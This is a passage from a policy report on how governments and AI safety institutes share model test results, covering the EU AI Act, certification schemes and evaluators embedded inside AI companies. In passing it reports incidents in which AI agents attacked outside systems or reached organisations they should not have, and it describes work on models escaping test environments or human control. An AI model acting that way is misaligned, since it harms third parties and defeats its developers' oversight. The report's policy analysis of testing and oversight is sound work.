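| United States | April 2024 | Joint tests, research and staff exchanges | Yes, within laws and contracts | Yes, as a plan | No |
| Canada | May 2024 | Expertise in testing and joint research | Not specified | Not mentioned | No |
| Singapore | November 2024 | Research, standards and guidance | Not specified | Not mentioned | No |
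| Australia | May 2026 | Best practice in evaluation | "Research findings" | Not mentioned | No |
| Germany | June 2026 | Cooperation on understanding and managing risks | Not specified | Not mentioned | The partner is the national government |

The American agreement provides for the most sharing. The Australian one promises research findings, but these could be general lessons, such as how the token limit affects a score, rather than results for a particular unreleased model. The joint statement with Germany is a broad commitment by two governments. German authorities will help enforce European AI law, but the statement doesn't appear to promise them any test results.

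These agreements still have practical value. For example, an Australian tester who knows whom to call at UK AISI can ask why a score looks odd, and may get an explanation that the report left out. The agreements also make it easier to share information quickly after an incident. But foreign governments probably can't rely on them for early warning about the next dangerous model.

### Sorting what to share

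Thurnherr's paper offers a more systematic way to decide. Thurnherr, a researcher at King's College London, starts with information that would be useful to share and asks two questions about it:

- Could it contain sensitive information that belongs to a company?
- Could a leak help someone build more capable AI or increase the risk to national security?

If both answers are no, the institutes should share the information with the Network by default. If either answer is yes, they should not, though they might still share it with a trusted ally. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, they should decide case by case.

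The default class contains standards for evaluations and risk management, testing software such as Inspect, definitions of AI incidents, and lessons about running an institute. Sharing these has few downsides and saves other institutes from repeating the work. It may also reduce conflicting demands on companies.

The case-by-case class includes test results shared after a model's release, early research, forecasts and detailed testing methods. Whether to share them depends largely on how detailed they are. A method for getting dangerous abilities out of a model could help another institute test it properly, but it could also help a criminal who obtained a copy.

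Thurnherr would not normally give the Network results before a model's release, access to unreleased models, companies' technical secrets or detailed reports of security incidents at AI companies. A leak could help a company's competitors and hostile countries, and would make the company less willing to cooperate.

Sharing too much of the harmless material also has drawbacks. Preparing it takes staff time, and institutes that all copy the same method may copy its mistakes. Thurnherr mentions these problems but leaves them out of the two questions. Thurnherr calls the framework provisional and expects it to need frequent changes, for instance if governments get the power to make companies share information.

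### One hacking result at three levels of detail

For example, UK AISI and CAISI could have described the same result from their joint test of Kimi K3 in one sentence, in a table of scores or in full transcripts of every attempt.

| Level of detail | What it contains | Company secrets? | Harm from a leak? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline finding | Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks once someone gives it a way in | No | Little | Share by default |
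| Score table | Average of 17 of 32 steps, one complete attack in ten attempts, and the token limit | Probably not | Unclear | Case by case |
| Full transcripts | Every command, the computer's replies and the route through the network | Unclear | Yes | Hold back or share with a trusted ally |

Sharing the headline result clearly does more good than harm. Without it, a small business would have no reason to hurry its software updates. Attackers would also learn that Kimi K3 is worth trying, which is a real harm, but anyone could soon download the model and find that out.

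The score table is more useful to another government because it shows how reliable the attack was and how long the testers let it run. An official who sees that the attack failed nine times in ten might issue a warning rather than emergency instructions. The table would be more sensitive if it listed every task separately, since attackers could then see what the model was best at. UK AISI and CAISI published the main scores, so they evidently judged that the benefit outweighed the risk.

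Transcripts would let another institute check whether the model had cheated or run into a faulty tool. They would also show how to get through UK AISI's private range, and if a developer trained a model on them, the range would be spoiled for later tests. Thurnherr's two questions don't directly cover this danger, which exists even if no attacker sees the transcripts. A partner that needed to check the result could read a few selected transcripts with the most sensitive commands removed.

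If the model were instead an American one a week before its launch, even the headline would reveal that the company had a new model and roughly what it could do. Under Thurnherr's framework, UK AISI would withhold all three versions from the Network and might share them only with a trusted ally. After the launch, it could treat the headline like the one for Kimi K3 and reconsider the table. The transcripts might still have to stay private because they could contain details of the company's safeguards or testing methods.

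The company's permission could change who may see the results and what can be passed to other countries. If the company agreed in advance that UK AISI could share a short summary on launch day, the institute wouldn't have to negotiate in the busiest week of the project.

### How the framework compares with 2026

Governments shared most freely where Thurnherr thought sharing would be easiest. The International Network published guidance on automated tests in July, and UK AISI released more of its testing software. The American review of hacking ability was the exception. Thurnherr would by default share standards for choosing and testing models, but the White House classified its tests and did not share the framework. There is a better case for keeping the threshold secret, since Thurnherr accepts that each country may want to set its own.

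UK AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview before the public could use the model, while CAISI has not published its results for American models that have been on sale for months. In both cases, permission from the company or the government seems to have mattered more than whether the model had been released.

Thurnherr's framework also assumes that the two institutes control what they share. In June, officials above CAISI reportedly decided what it could publish, and Stan reported that in September the White House asked companies to keep new models from UK AISI. Thurnherr had suggested that access to unreleased models might be suitable for sharing between close allies, but the White House opposed even that for some weeks. The reported reversal in October gave companies "greater latitude to cooperate with Britain", in the words of The Straits Times, but it did not mention any other country.

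Security incidents were easier to share than the framework suggests. Thurnherr put detailed reports of incidents at AI companies in the most restricted class, but less detailed ones could be shared more widely. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI all publicly disclosed incidents involving their agents. Other testers could then check their own systems for the same faults. Most of the harm from disclosing such an incident comes from describing an unfixed weakness, so the institute can publish more once it has fixed the weakness.

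The two questions also concentrate on what the sender might lose, and leave out who will receive the information and what the recipient could do with it. A score table might help an Australian institute check its methods, a German hospital prepare for attacks or a regulator open an investigation. The risk of a leak could be the same in all three cases, but the company would probably object only to the third. None of Britain's announced bilateral agreements promises test results to a regulator.

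## Whether the European Union's regulator could use British or American results

The European Commission's AI Office works on testing methods with the British and American institutes through the International Network. It also enforces the EU's AI Act, under which the Commission can fine AI companies. The Act doesn't stop the Office from using a British or American test result, but the Office would first have to obtain the result and then show that it was good enough to act on.

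The European Commission's AI Office has good reason to want outside help. Shortly before its full powers took effect, only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff.

### What the Commission can demand

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose failure or misuse could do harm across the EU. Article 55 requires their developers to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The two models that the institutes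 tested together in 2024 are in that group.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information | It needs them to check whether the company is complying |
| 92 | Test a model itself or appoint outside experts to do it | The company's information is insufficient, or there may be a systemic risk |
| 93 | Ask a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
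| 101 | Fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company has had a chance to respond |

When the European Commission tests a model itself, it can get far more access than UK AISI. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand anything the developer's employees can use, including the source code and the trained parameters. It can also order the company to switch off logging, which UK AISI can only request. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the Act, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

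British results could be useful to the Commission even though it has these powers. It has to adopt a formal decision and find specialists before it can run a test, and a British result may already exist. Even a short summary could help it choose which model to test first.

### Through the developer's own report

The Commission could most simply get a result from the company whose model the institute tested. Companies can sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to help show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), signatories should give the AI Office a "Model Report" by the time they launch a model. The report must justify the company's view that the risks are acceptable.

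Under Measure 7.3, a company provides all test results relevant to understanding those risks, an explanation of how the testers scored them, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. Under Measure 7.4, it also includes any available reports from outside evaluators who took part. Signatories have to use such evaluators unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or they can't find any after a reasonable effort, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A test by UK AISI could therefore help a company keep its commitments in Europe.

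There are two exceptions. Under Measure 7.4, a company can leave out an outside report if existing confidentiality obligations require it, and the evaluator keeps control over publication. Measure 7.7 lets the company black out parts of the Model Report only if national security law requires it. So an ordinary confidentiality clause could keep CAISI's own report out of the file, but it would not by itself justify blacking out the company's results. A classified assessment by the National Security Agency would probably stay secret.

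OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before UK AISI published its findings from testing the model. If OpenAI had included those findings in a Model Report at launch, the AI Office could have read them about two weeks before the public. However, a company acting in good faith can send an interim report at launch and the full report up to 15 business days later. If OpenAI had used all of that time, the full report would have arrived after UK AISI published its findings.

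A British finding can also matter after launch. Under Measure 7.6, companies are supposed to update their reports when they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds. If UK AISI found an easy way round a model's protections against biological misuse, the company might have to update its report even if UK AISI never contacted the AI Office.

The AI Office could give considerable weight to a test result in a Model Report, because the company would find it hard to dispute a test it had used to justify a launch. But the company might have quoted only the most favourable part of a longer report, so the AI Office would need to ask for the full report.

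It is unclear whether any company has submitted an unpublished British or American result in this way. The AI Office receives the full reports, while the public gets at most a summary. A company that hasn't signed the Code must still comply with the Act, but it can demonstrate compliance in another way.

### From an institute under a confidentiality arrangement

An institute could also send a result directly to the Commission. Article 78 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*, allows the Commission and EU countries to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" once they have a confidentiality arrangement with the other country.

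This provision matters mostly for information leaving the EU. Although "exchange" covers both directions, the Commission probably doesn't need special permission to receive a report that a foreign institute chooses to send. The Act also can't oblige Britain or the United States to send one. Whether their institutes can share a report depends on British and American law and on the institutes' agreements with companies.

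The word "regulatory" is a problem too, because neither UK AISI nor CAISI is a regulator. If UK AISI sent the AI Office a test result and asked for part of a company's Model Report in return, Article 78(5) might not allow the AI Office to provide it. Article 78(4) preserves existing rights to exchange information and issue warnings across borders. Those rights could be enough in an emergency, but they are a weak basis for regular cooperation.

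The Commission could use a confidential British result as a lead without citing it. For example, UK AISI might privately tell the AI Office that a model's filters failed when a user split a dangerous question into several harmless ones. The AI Office could then ask the company under Article 91 how it had tested for this, and the company's answer would be the evidence instead of the British report.

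Using the result to justify a fine would be much harder. The Commission would have to send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The company would get every document the findings mentioned, with confidential parts blacked out. Its outside lawyers and technical experts could normally read the whole file unredacted, but would have to keep it secret.

Under the Commission's procedural rules, anyone who voluntarily supplies a document accepts that the company's side may see it. UK AISI might therefore have to let experts hired by OpenAI read the transcripts of its private hacking tests. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances if disclosure would do too much harm. The rules also protect confidential information supplied by "other competent authorities", but it isn't clear whether a testing body without regulatory powers counts as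 one. In any case, the Commission can disclose what it needs to prove a breach.

The Commission might also be able to appoint a foreign institute as its outside expert under Article 92, since the published rules don't appear to rule this out. But under those rules it must consider any contracts between the expert and an AI company over at least the previous 12 months. UK AISI's partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft might count against it, although it needs such partnerships to test unreleased models.

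Neither institute has announced an arrangement to send the AI Office confidential results. The closest public example is the Network's 2025 hacking tests, in which the AI Office took part. Those tests used open-weight models, so they didn't involve any company's secrets.

### From what the institutes publish

The AI Office can read a public report without anyone's permission, and the Act gives it ways to respond. A scientific panel of independent experts, most of them academics, advises the Commission. If the panel sends a formal warning about a model, known as a qualified alert, the AI Office can test the model (European Commission, *Article 92*). If the panel gives good reasons, it can also ask the Commission to request information from a company. So a panel member who read about the GPT-6.2 Astra test could start a process that ended with the Commission running its own version of the test.

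The Code also gives the International Network a small role. Under Measure 2.1, companies listing the risks their models might pose are supposed to consider information from the AI Office, the scientific panel and, if the AI Office has endorsed them for this purpose, initiatives such as the Network. This could help a Network warning reach every signatory. But the measure doesn't mention results from individual institutes, and a company that considers a warning may still conclude that its model is safe.

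How much a published result can prove depends on whether it names the model and which version was tested. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the two institutes referred to the best American models without naming them, so the Commission could hardly use those scores against a particular company. Many British results on hacking name the model but come from tests of versions without the usual safeguards. A company could object that nobody in Europe can buy that version.

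That objection is only partly right. The Code calls for companies to compare a model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when testers bring out the most it can do. A British test without safeguards could provide the second part. It would show how much depends on the safeguards, and the Commission could then ask how well they work.

The AI Office is also developing a way to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to specialists from 19 organisations in July, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The office wants evaluators to be free from a developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. UK AISI should score well on financial independence because the British government funds it. It might score less well on operational independence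 because companies decide when it gets a model and for how long.

These criteria wouldn't detect every conflict of interest. CAISI is independent of OpenAI, but part of its job is to protect American companies from foreign regulation. The AI Office should take that into account if it ever receives a reassuring CAISI report on an American model.

A tester's track record may also be hard to judge. The AI Office plans to hold a workshop in January 2027 on evaluators who work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks how to give evaluators credit for work they can't publish. CAISI would need such credit, because most of its results for American models are secret.

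No published Commission decision appears to rely on a British or American test, but public information has probably prompted enforcement. In August 2026, the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies after several widely reported hacking incidents (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

### What the Commission wanted to know in 2026

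Those requests went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said they didn't cover every developer because some had already been in close dialogue with the Commission (Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026)). OpenAI and Anthropic may have been among those left out at first. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported in October that both had given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

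The inquiries concern two of the summer's incidents: the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face and the Anthropic model's access to three outside organisations. The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected anyone in the EU, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

Virkkunen described the Commission's first requests more generally as covering security, outside evaluation and monitoring how people use models. UK AISI's work could help with each, but only to a limited extent.

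| What the Commission asks about | What UK AISI could contribute | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Security, including whether a model can break out of its test environment | Evidence of how well a model attacks networks | How well the company's own environment holds the model |
| Outside evaluation | Confirmation that it tested a model, and with how much time and access | Whether the company acted on the findings |
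| Monitoring of use | Attempts to get past a company's safeguards and monitors | What the company does about real customers who misuse a model |

The Commission mainly wants to know how a company behaves, while most of UK AISI's tests measure what a model can do. For example, what Mythos 5 did in UK AISI's own incident in July is relevant to how carefully Anthropic should contain the model. But the incident happened in a test that UK AISI had designed, so it can't show whether Anthropic's own test environments were secure.

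It is also disputed whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research. Some lawyers argue that this puts testing inside a company beyond the Commission's reach. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, as Stanciuc reported. The Code supports the Commission's position, since companies that follow it must manage risks throughout a model's life, including before launch, but it is voluntary and can't extend the law.

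If the lawyers are right, the exemption would also limit how the Commission can use pre-launch results. A worrying British result might not show that the company was breaking the Act when the model was tested. The result would be more useful once the company sold the model in the EU, because the company would then have to explain why it considered the risks acceptable. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations and might never sell it in the EU.

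By early December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources thought it could open formal investigations that month or in January. Both incidents became public before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, which may give the companies another argument.

### Whether companies would share less

UK AISI depends on companies that can refuse to work with it. If its findings could lead to a European fine, a company would have a reason to give UK AISI less access, or to insist on a contract that forbids sharing. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. Even a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of paying it would cost the company €6 million on average, far more than a typical test costs.

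The effect would probably be worst for the most dangerous models. A company that expected a good result could still invite UK AISI to test its model and advertise the outcome, but a company that suspected a serious weakness would have the strongest reason to avoid testing, for example by claiming a scheduling problem. UK AISI might then test as many models as before but find fewer weaknesses.

Safeguard testing could suffer most if results were shared with a regulator. OpenAI's engineers would probably be less open with UK AISI than they were in 2025 if every weakness they discussed went into a regulator's file. Companies have already resisted compulsory access for outside testers. One industry submission on a draft of the Code, published in the German parliament's lobby register as *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, preferred access for selected assessors under strict security and confidentiality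 rules.

The best reply is that companies already have to give the Commission much of this information. Under Article 91, it can request documents the Act requires them to keep and anything else it needs to check compliance, according to Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024). Signatories of the Code also promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. A company that refused to let UK AISI test its model would still have these obligations, and would also have to find another outside evaluator or explain why it didn't need one.

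Companies may resist such requests by claiming the information is a trade secret. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warned that simply claiming confidentiality could often delay enforcement, because the Act had no built-in way to settle such disputes. The Commission's 2026 rules partly deal with this for formal proceedings. The Commission can demand a justification for each document and treat the information as not confidential if the company doesn't provide one.

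Still, if a company doesn't let UK AISI test its model, and the company's own testers miss a weakness that UK AISI would have found, the Commission has no result to request. The Commission could look for the weakness itself, but its 40 safety specialists can't examine every model closely. Companies' existing duties therefore weaken the case for secrecy but don't remove it.

A sensible compromise would be for UK AISI to keep early discussions about a weakness confidential while the company repaired it. The company could agree in advance that the AI Office would get a summary of the findings at launch, including any serious weakness that remained. Engineers could then speak fairly freely during testing, and the company couldn't use confidentiality to hide a problem it had decided not to fix.

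Compulsory testing would also reduce the conflict, since a company couldn't respond to a fine by refusing the next test. But people who have to cooperate don't always volunteer the most useful information. The leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for compulsory testing in September, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### South Korea's smaller fines

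South Korea has a milder version of the same problem. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI systems to assess and reduce risks, and to report to the science ministry. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. South Korea's AI safety institute, which belongs to the International Network, is at a government-funded research institute rather than inside the ministry.

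Because the fines are small, a large American company would have little financial reason to keep a British result from the Korean ministry. It might worry more that competitors would see the result, or that another regulator would ask for the same information. Small fines also give the ministry less power to compel a reluctant company to answer, so it may depend more than the Commission does on results that companies and foreign institutes choose to share.

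## Ways to share testing between governments

A country such as South Korea can wait for whatever results companies and foreign institutes choose to send it, or it can agree in advance with other governments on how to share testing. The table compares five ways to share it.

| Arrangement | What it requires | What it saves | How it can fail | Closest British or American practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
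| Separate tests with common methods | Staff and access in every country | The work of inventing methods | A country without access has nothing to test | The International Network's guidance and UK AISI's Inspect software |
| Joint tests with divided tasks | Access for all partners at once, and permission to exchange findings | Repeated work | If one partner makes a mistake, nobody else covers its part | The two institutes' work on different OpenAI products in 2025 |
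| One lead tester on whom others rely | Trust in the lead, which must be free to pass on its results | Staff and access in every other country | The lead's mistakes mislead everyone, and if it loses access nobody has a result | Nothing formal, though any government can use UK AISI's published results |
| Mutual recognition of certificates | An agreed pass mark and approved testers | Repeated tests and repeated decisions | The pass mark goes out of date, or one country is too lenient | None for AI models, though both countries belong to a scheme for IT products |
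| An independent evaluator whose reports all governments can read | Companies' cooperation and a secure source of money | Government testing staff | The company removes the evidence from the report | None by either government, though AI companies have begun to admit such evaluators |

Reliance leaves each government free to decide for itself. If Canada relied on a British test, Canadian officials would read the result and draw their own conclusions. If Canada had agreed to recognise British certificates, it would have to treat a model that passed in Britain as if it had passed in Canada.

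### Five governments and one model

Suppose five governments each want a two-week test of the same unreleased model. If they take turns, the last one finishes after ten weeks. If the company launches the model after four weeks, only the first two governments will have finished by then. All five could test at the same time and finish in two weeks, but the company would have to support five teams during the busiest part of the project.

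The next table counts the work in team-weeks, meaning one team working for one week.

| Arrangement | Time | Work | Teams with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests, one after another | 10 weeks | 10 team-weeks | 5 |
| Separate tests at once | 2 weeks | 10 team-weeks | 5 |
| One test divided equally | 2 working days, plus coordination | 2 team-weeks, plus coordination | 5 |
| One lead tester | 2 weeks | 2 team-weeks | 1 |
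| One approved tester that issues a certificate | 2 weeks, plus the review of its work | 2 team-weeks, plus the review | 1 |
| One independent evaluator | 2 weeks | 2 team-weeks, none of them by governments | 1 |

The divided test is unlikely to be finished in two working days, because some runs take longer than that and people have to check the results. The governments would do better to use the full two weeks and give each team one subject, such as hacking or biology. This would not save time or staff, but each subject would get five times as much attention.

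A lead tester saves eight team-weeks and four sets of access, but the other governments have to trust it. If each team again had a 70% chance of finding a particular weakness, a lead tester would miss it for all five governments 30% of the time. Five independent teams would all miss it only about 0.2% of the time:

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.002

Real teams are less independent than that, but the governments could recover part of the benefit with little extra work. If each of the other four spent one working day supplying some of its own tasks and checking how the lead scored them, the total would rise from 2 to 2.8 team-weeks. The lead would run the tasks, so the company wouldn't have to admit another team.

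UK AISI has the staff and experience to lead, but if it had been the lead in September 2026, the White House's request would have cut off all five governments. A group that relied on one tester would need a second institute ready to take over, preferably one with its own agreements with the companies.

### Security certificates for IT products

Governments have recognised each other's security tests of products such as firewalls and smart cards for more than 25 years, using a shared set of rules called the Common Criteria. Experts first write down what a type of product must do. A manufacturer then submits its product to an approved laboratory, which tests it against those requirements. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. The other members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept that certificate, so the manufacturer doesn't have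 to repeat the test in each country.

Members do not accept every certificate, however. Germany's federal cybersecurity office (BSI) explains in *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* that the current version of the arrangement replaced the 2000 version in September 2014. It covers certificates that use requirements written jointly for a type of product. Otherwise, it generally covers only the lowest two of seven levels, which indicate how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. The 2000 version covered the lowest four. So after 14 years, governments accepted less of each other's deeper testing unless they had agreed in detail on what to test.

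Some Common Criteria members accept certificates without issuing any. Cyprus joined on those terms in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. A country with no AI institute could similarly accept test results from countries that have one. Members that issue certificates periodically inspect each other's certification bodies, which gives countries like Cyprus some protection against careless certification.

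The arrangement also works because many countries make IT products, and each wants its manufacturers to be able to sell abroad without another test. Most leading AI developers, however, are American, so the United States would gain little from accepting British or French certificates in exchange for having its own accepted. It might gain more from foreign testers' skills, but it can use those without recognising their certificates.

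Another difference is that people can specify fairly precisely what a firewall must do, whereas nobody has agreed how many of the 32 steps in UK AISI's simulated attack a model may complete before it is too dangerous to release. The answer would also depend on the model's safeguards and on how well companies defend their networks.

AI tests also go out of date faster. In late 2025, a Common Criteria group sought public comment on changes to its drive encryption tests, which is sensible for a standard that manufacturers will use for years. UK AISI needed a harder cyber range within months of a model first completing The Last Ones. If governments had spent a year negotiating a pass mark for The Last Ones, it would no longer have distinguished between the best models by the time they agreed.

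### Shared reviews of medicines

Medicines regulators share work without having to accept each other's decisions. The regulators of Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom do this through the Access Consortium, which began in 2007. The UK joined in October 2020, according to Health Canada's *Access Consortium*. A company can send one application to all the participating regulators at the same time, according to International Pharma's *CPHI Milan newsletter*. The regulators share the review, and then each decides whether to approve the medicine in its own country.

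The Access Consortium's *Terms of Reference*, last revised in November 2023, allow a regulator to give "significant weight" to another regulator's assessment, but each remains responsible for its own decisions. Members can opt out of any activity and leave with six months' notice. These terms make joining less risky because no member has to approve a medicine it distrusts.

Joining is difficult, though. A new member needs similar laws and comparable scientific staff, must already do its own assessments from scratch against the same international standards, and has to write its reports in English. The existing members must all agree to admit it, and they admit only one country at a time. These conditions make it easier for members to trust a review they didn't do themselves.

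Members treat shared information as confidential unless they agree otherwise, and exchange it through a secure online system. Separate agreements between the regulators contain the detailed rules. A company therefore knows before it applies which authorities will see its file, whereas an AI company that gives UK AISI access to a model might have to negotiate each request to share a result.

*Access Consortium strategy launched*, published by the British regulator, MHRA, gives an early count of 12 medicines that the consortium's members had evaluated together and another 16 that they were reviewing. The consortium now has separate procedures for new medicines, generic copies and biosimilars, which are close copies of biological medicines, according to the British government's page *Access Consortium*.

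The regulators also hold joint "pipeline meetings", where companies tell them about products still in development. AI institutes could easily do the same. If a developer told several institutes that it expected to have a model ready in March, they could agree who would test what and keep staff free for the work.

Four of the five countries also belong to the International Network, so their AI institutes could form a similar small group without waiting for the whole Network to agree. The group would include neither the United States nor the European Commission, so companies would worry less about fines, but it would have no influence over US government decisions about access.

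The main difference from AI is that a company can't sell a medicine without approval, so it has to provide the evidence. It also runs the clinical trials itself, and the regulators mostly review a file. Five regulators can read the same file with little extra risk, whereas five AI institutes that each wanted to test a model would all need access to the model itself. The institutes could come closer to the medicines system if one ran the tests and the others reviewed its report and selected transcripts.

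A medicine also stays the same while regulators review it, whereas an AI developer may still be changing its model.

### Whether governments could certify AI across borders

In a 2023 paper on the international governance of civilian AI, Robert Trager and colleagues went further and proposed using certificates to enforce safety rules worldwide. An international body would certify countries rather than companies or models, and countries could restrict trade with those whose oversight of AI fell short.

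The argument for an international system is fairly strong. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals for such a system, summarises it. Harm from AI can cross borders, and checking that developers follow the rules will probably require countries to cooperate, because many of them contribute to making AI hardware. Without an agreement, a government might also neglect safety for fear of falling behind a rival.

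In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) made a similar proposal. An international agency would check each country's AI rules, and countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. This would put strong pressure on countries that buy their chips abroad, but much less on the United States, whose companies design most of them.

The main argument against certificates is UK AISI's view in October 2024 that the science was "too nascent" for them. This is a serious objection to certifying models but a weaker one to certifying countries, because inspectors could check whether a country requires testing and investigates accidents without claiming that any model is safe. But if the tests a country requires are unreliable, its certificate will also be of little use.

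UK AISI's view doesn't appear to have changed. Scholefield and colleagues still cited it in 2025, and added that testers can't anticipate every way a model might cause harm. The Network's July 2026 guidance, which UK AISI helped write, doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it gives governments no basis for a common pass mark.

Scholefield and colleagues also discuss the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that succeeds may still not be dangerous in practice. He is right that success doesn't prove danger, since a model that answers biology questions well may not help anyone make a weapon. But failure is weaker evidence of safety than he suggests, because a model can fail when the testers give it poor tools or too little computing time.

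Researchers disagree about which models should need approval. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals with thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ computing operations used in training, a ten-thousandfold difference.

Governments could start by certifying company practices, which change more slowly than models. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021), in *AI Certification*, recommended focusing on lasting criteria for how a company is run, such as ethics training for developers, and updating the technical criteria as AI changes. A certificate could confirm, for instance, that a company lets outsiders test its models and meets a fixed deadline for repairing the weaknesses they report.

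Governments could also certify the testers, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri have proposed for private firms in Britain. France could accept a British certificate that a firm has competent staff and secure computers without accepting that every model the firm tests is safe.

### The plan to test once for many institutes

US AISI backed a plan of this kind before it became CAISI. In early 2025, it agreed to develop tests with Scale AI, an American company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. Scale would run the tests, and developers could "test their models once and share results with a global network" of institutes if they wanted to. Scale argued that this would spare governments the expense of building their own testing facilities and help smaller developers that had no agreement with an institute.

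The plan had two weaknesses. It suggested tests of mathematics, reasoning and coding, from which a foreign government could judge only indirectly whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. It also let the developer decide whether to share the results, so a company could publicise a good score and withhold a bad one. Governments could avoid this if companies had to choose the recipients before the test began.

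Scale promised more details within weeks, but it is unclear whether any developer used the scheme to send results to several institutes. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale, which would have given a foreign government good reason to want a second opinion on Scale's tests of Meta's models, and perhaps of models from Meta's competitors.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Nonprofit evaluators have since come closer to producing one report that every government can use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. If five governments had each assessed the same four companies, they would have needed 20 assessments.

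METR wrote that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. This was encouraging for a voluntary exercise. But METR was assessing the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes, so a government worried about biological weapons would have needed a different test.

In October 2026, Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wanted outsiders to see the information and publish their own conclusions. The six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants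 s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, though it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

The first results, published on 5 November, show how much this exception matters. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other AI developers. METR could still list the kinds of important evidence that were missing.

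METR was nevertheless willing to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A foreign government could ask Anthropic questions based on that conclusion, although it couldn't check most of the reasoning itself.

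OpenAI announced a more limited programme on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to escape human control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work may be less useful to governments.

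OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but also thought the access fell short of Altman's promise.

Under the terms Apollo accepted, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Other governments should ask for testers to have the same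 right in any report they intend to use, so that they can see where the evidence is weak.

Evaluators inside a company can also find problems that a test shortly before launch would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face incident arose long before the final version of the model, so testing only that version could not have caught it. Apollo benefits from this argument because it wants to work as an embedded evaluator, but UK AISI has also warned that risks now appear during development.

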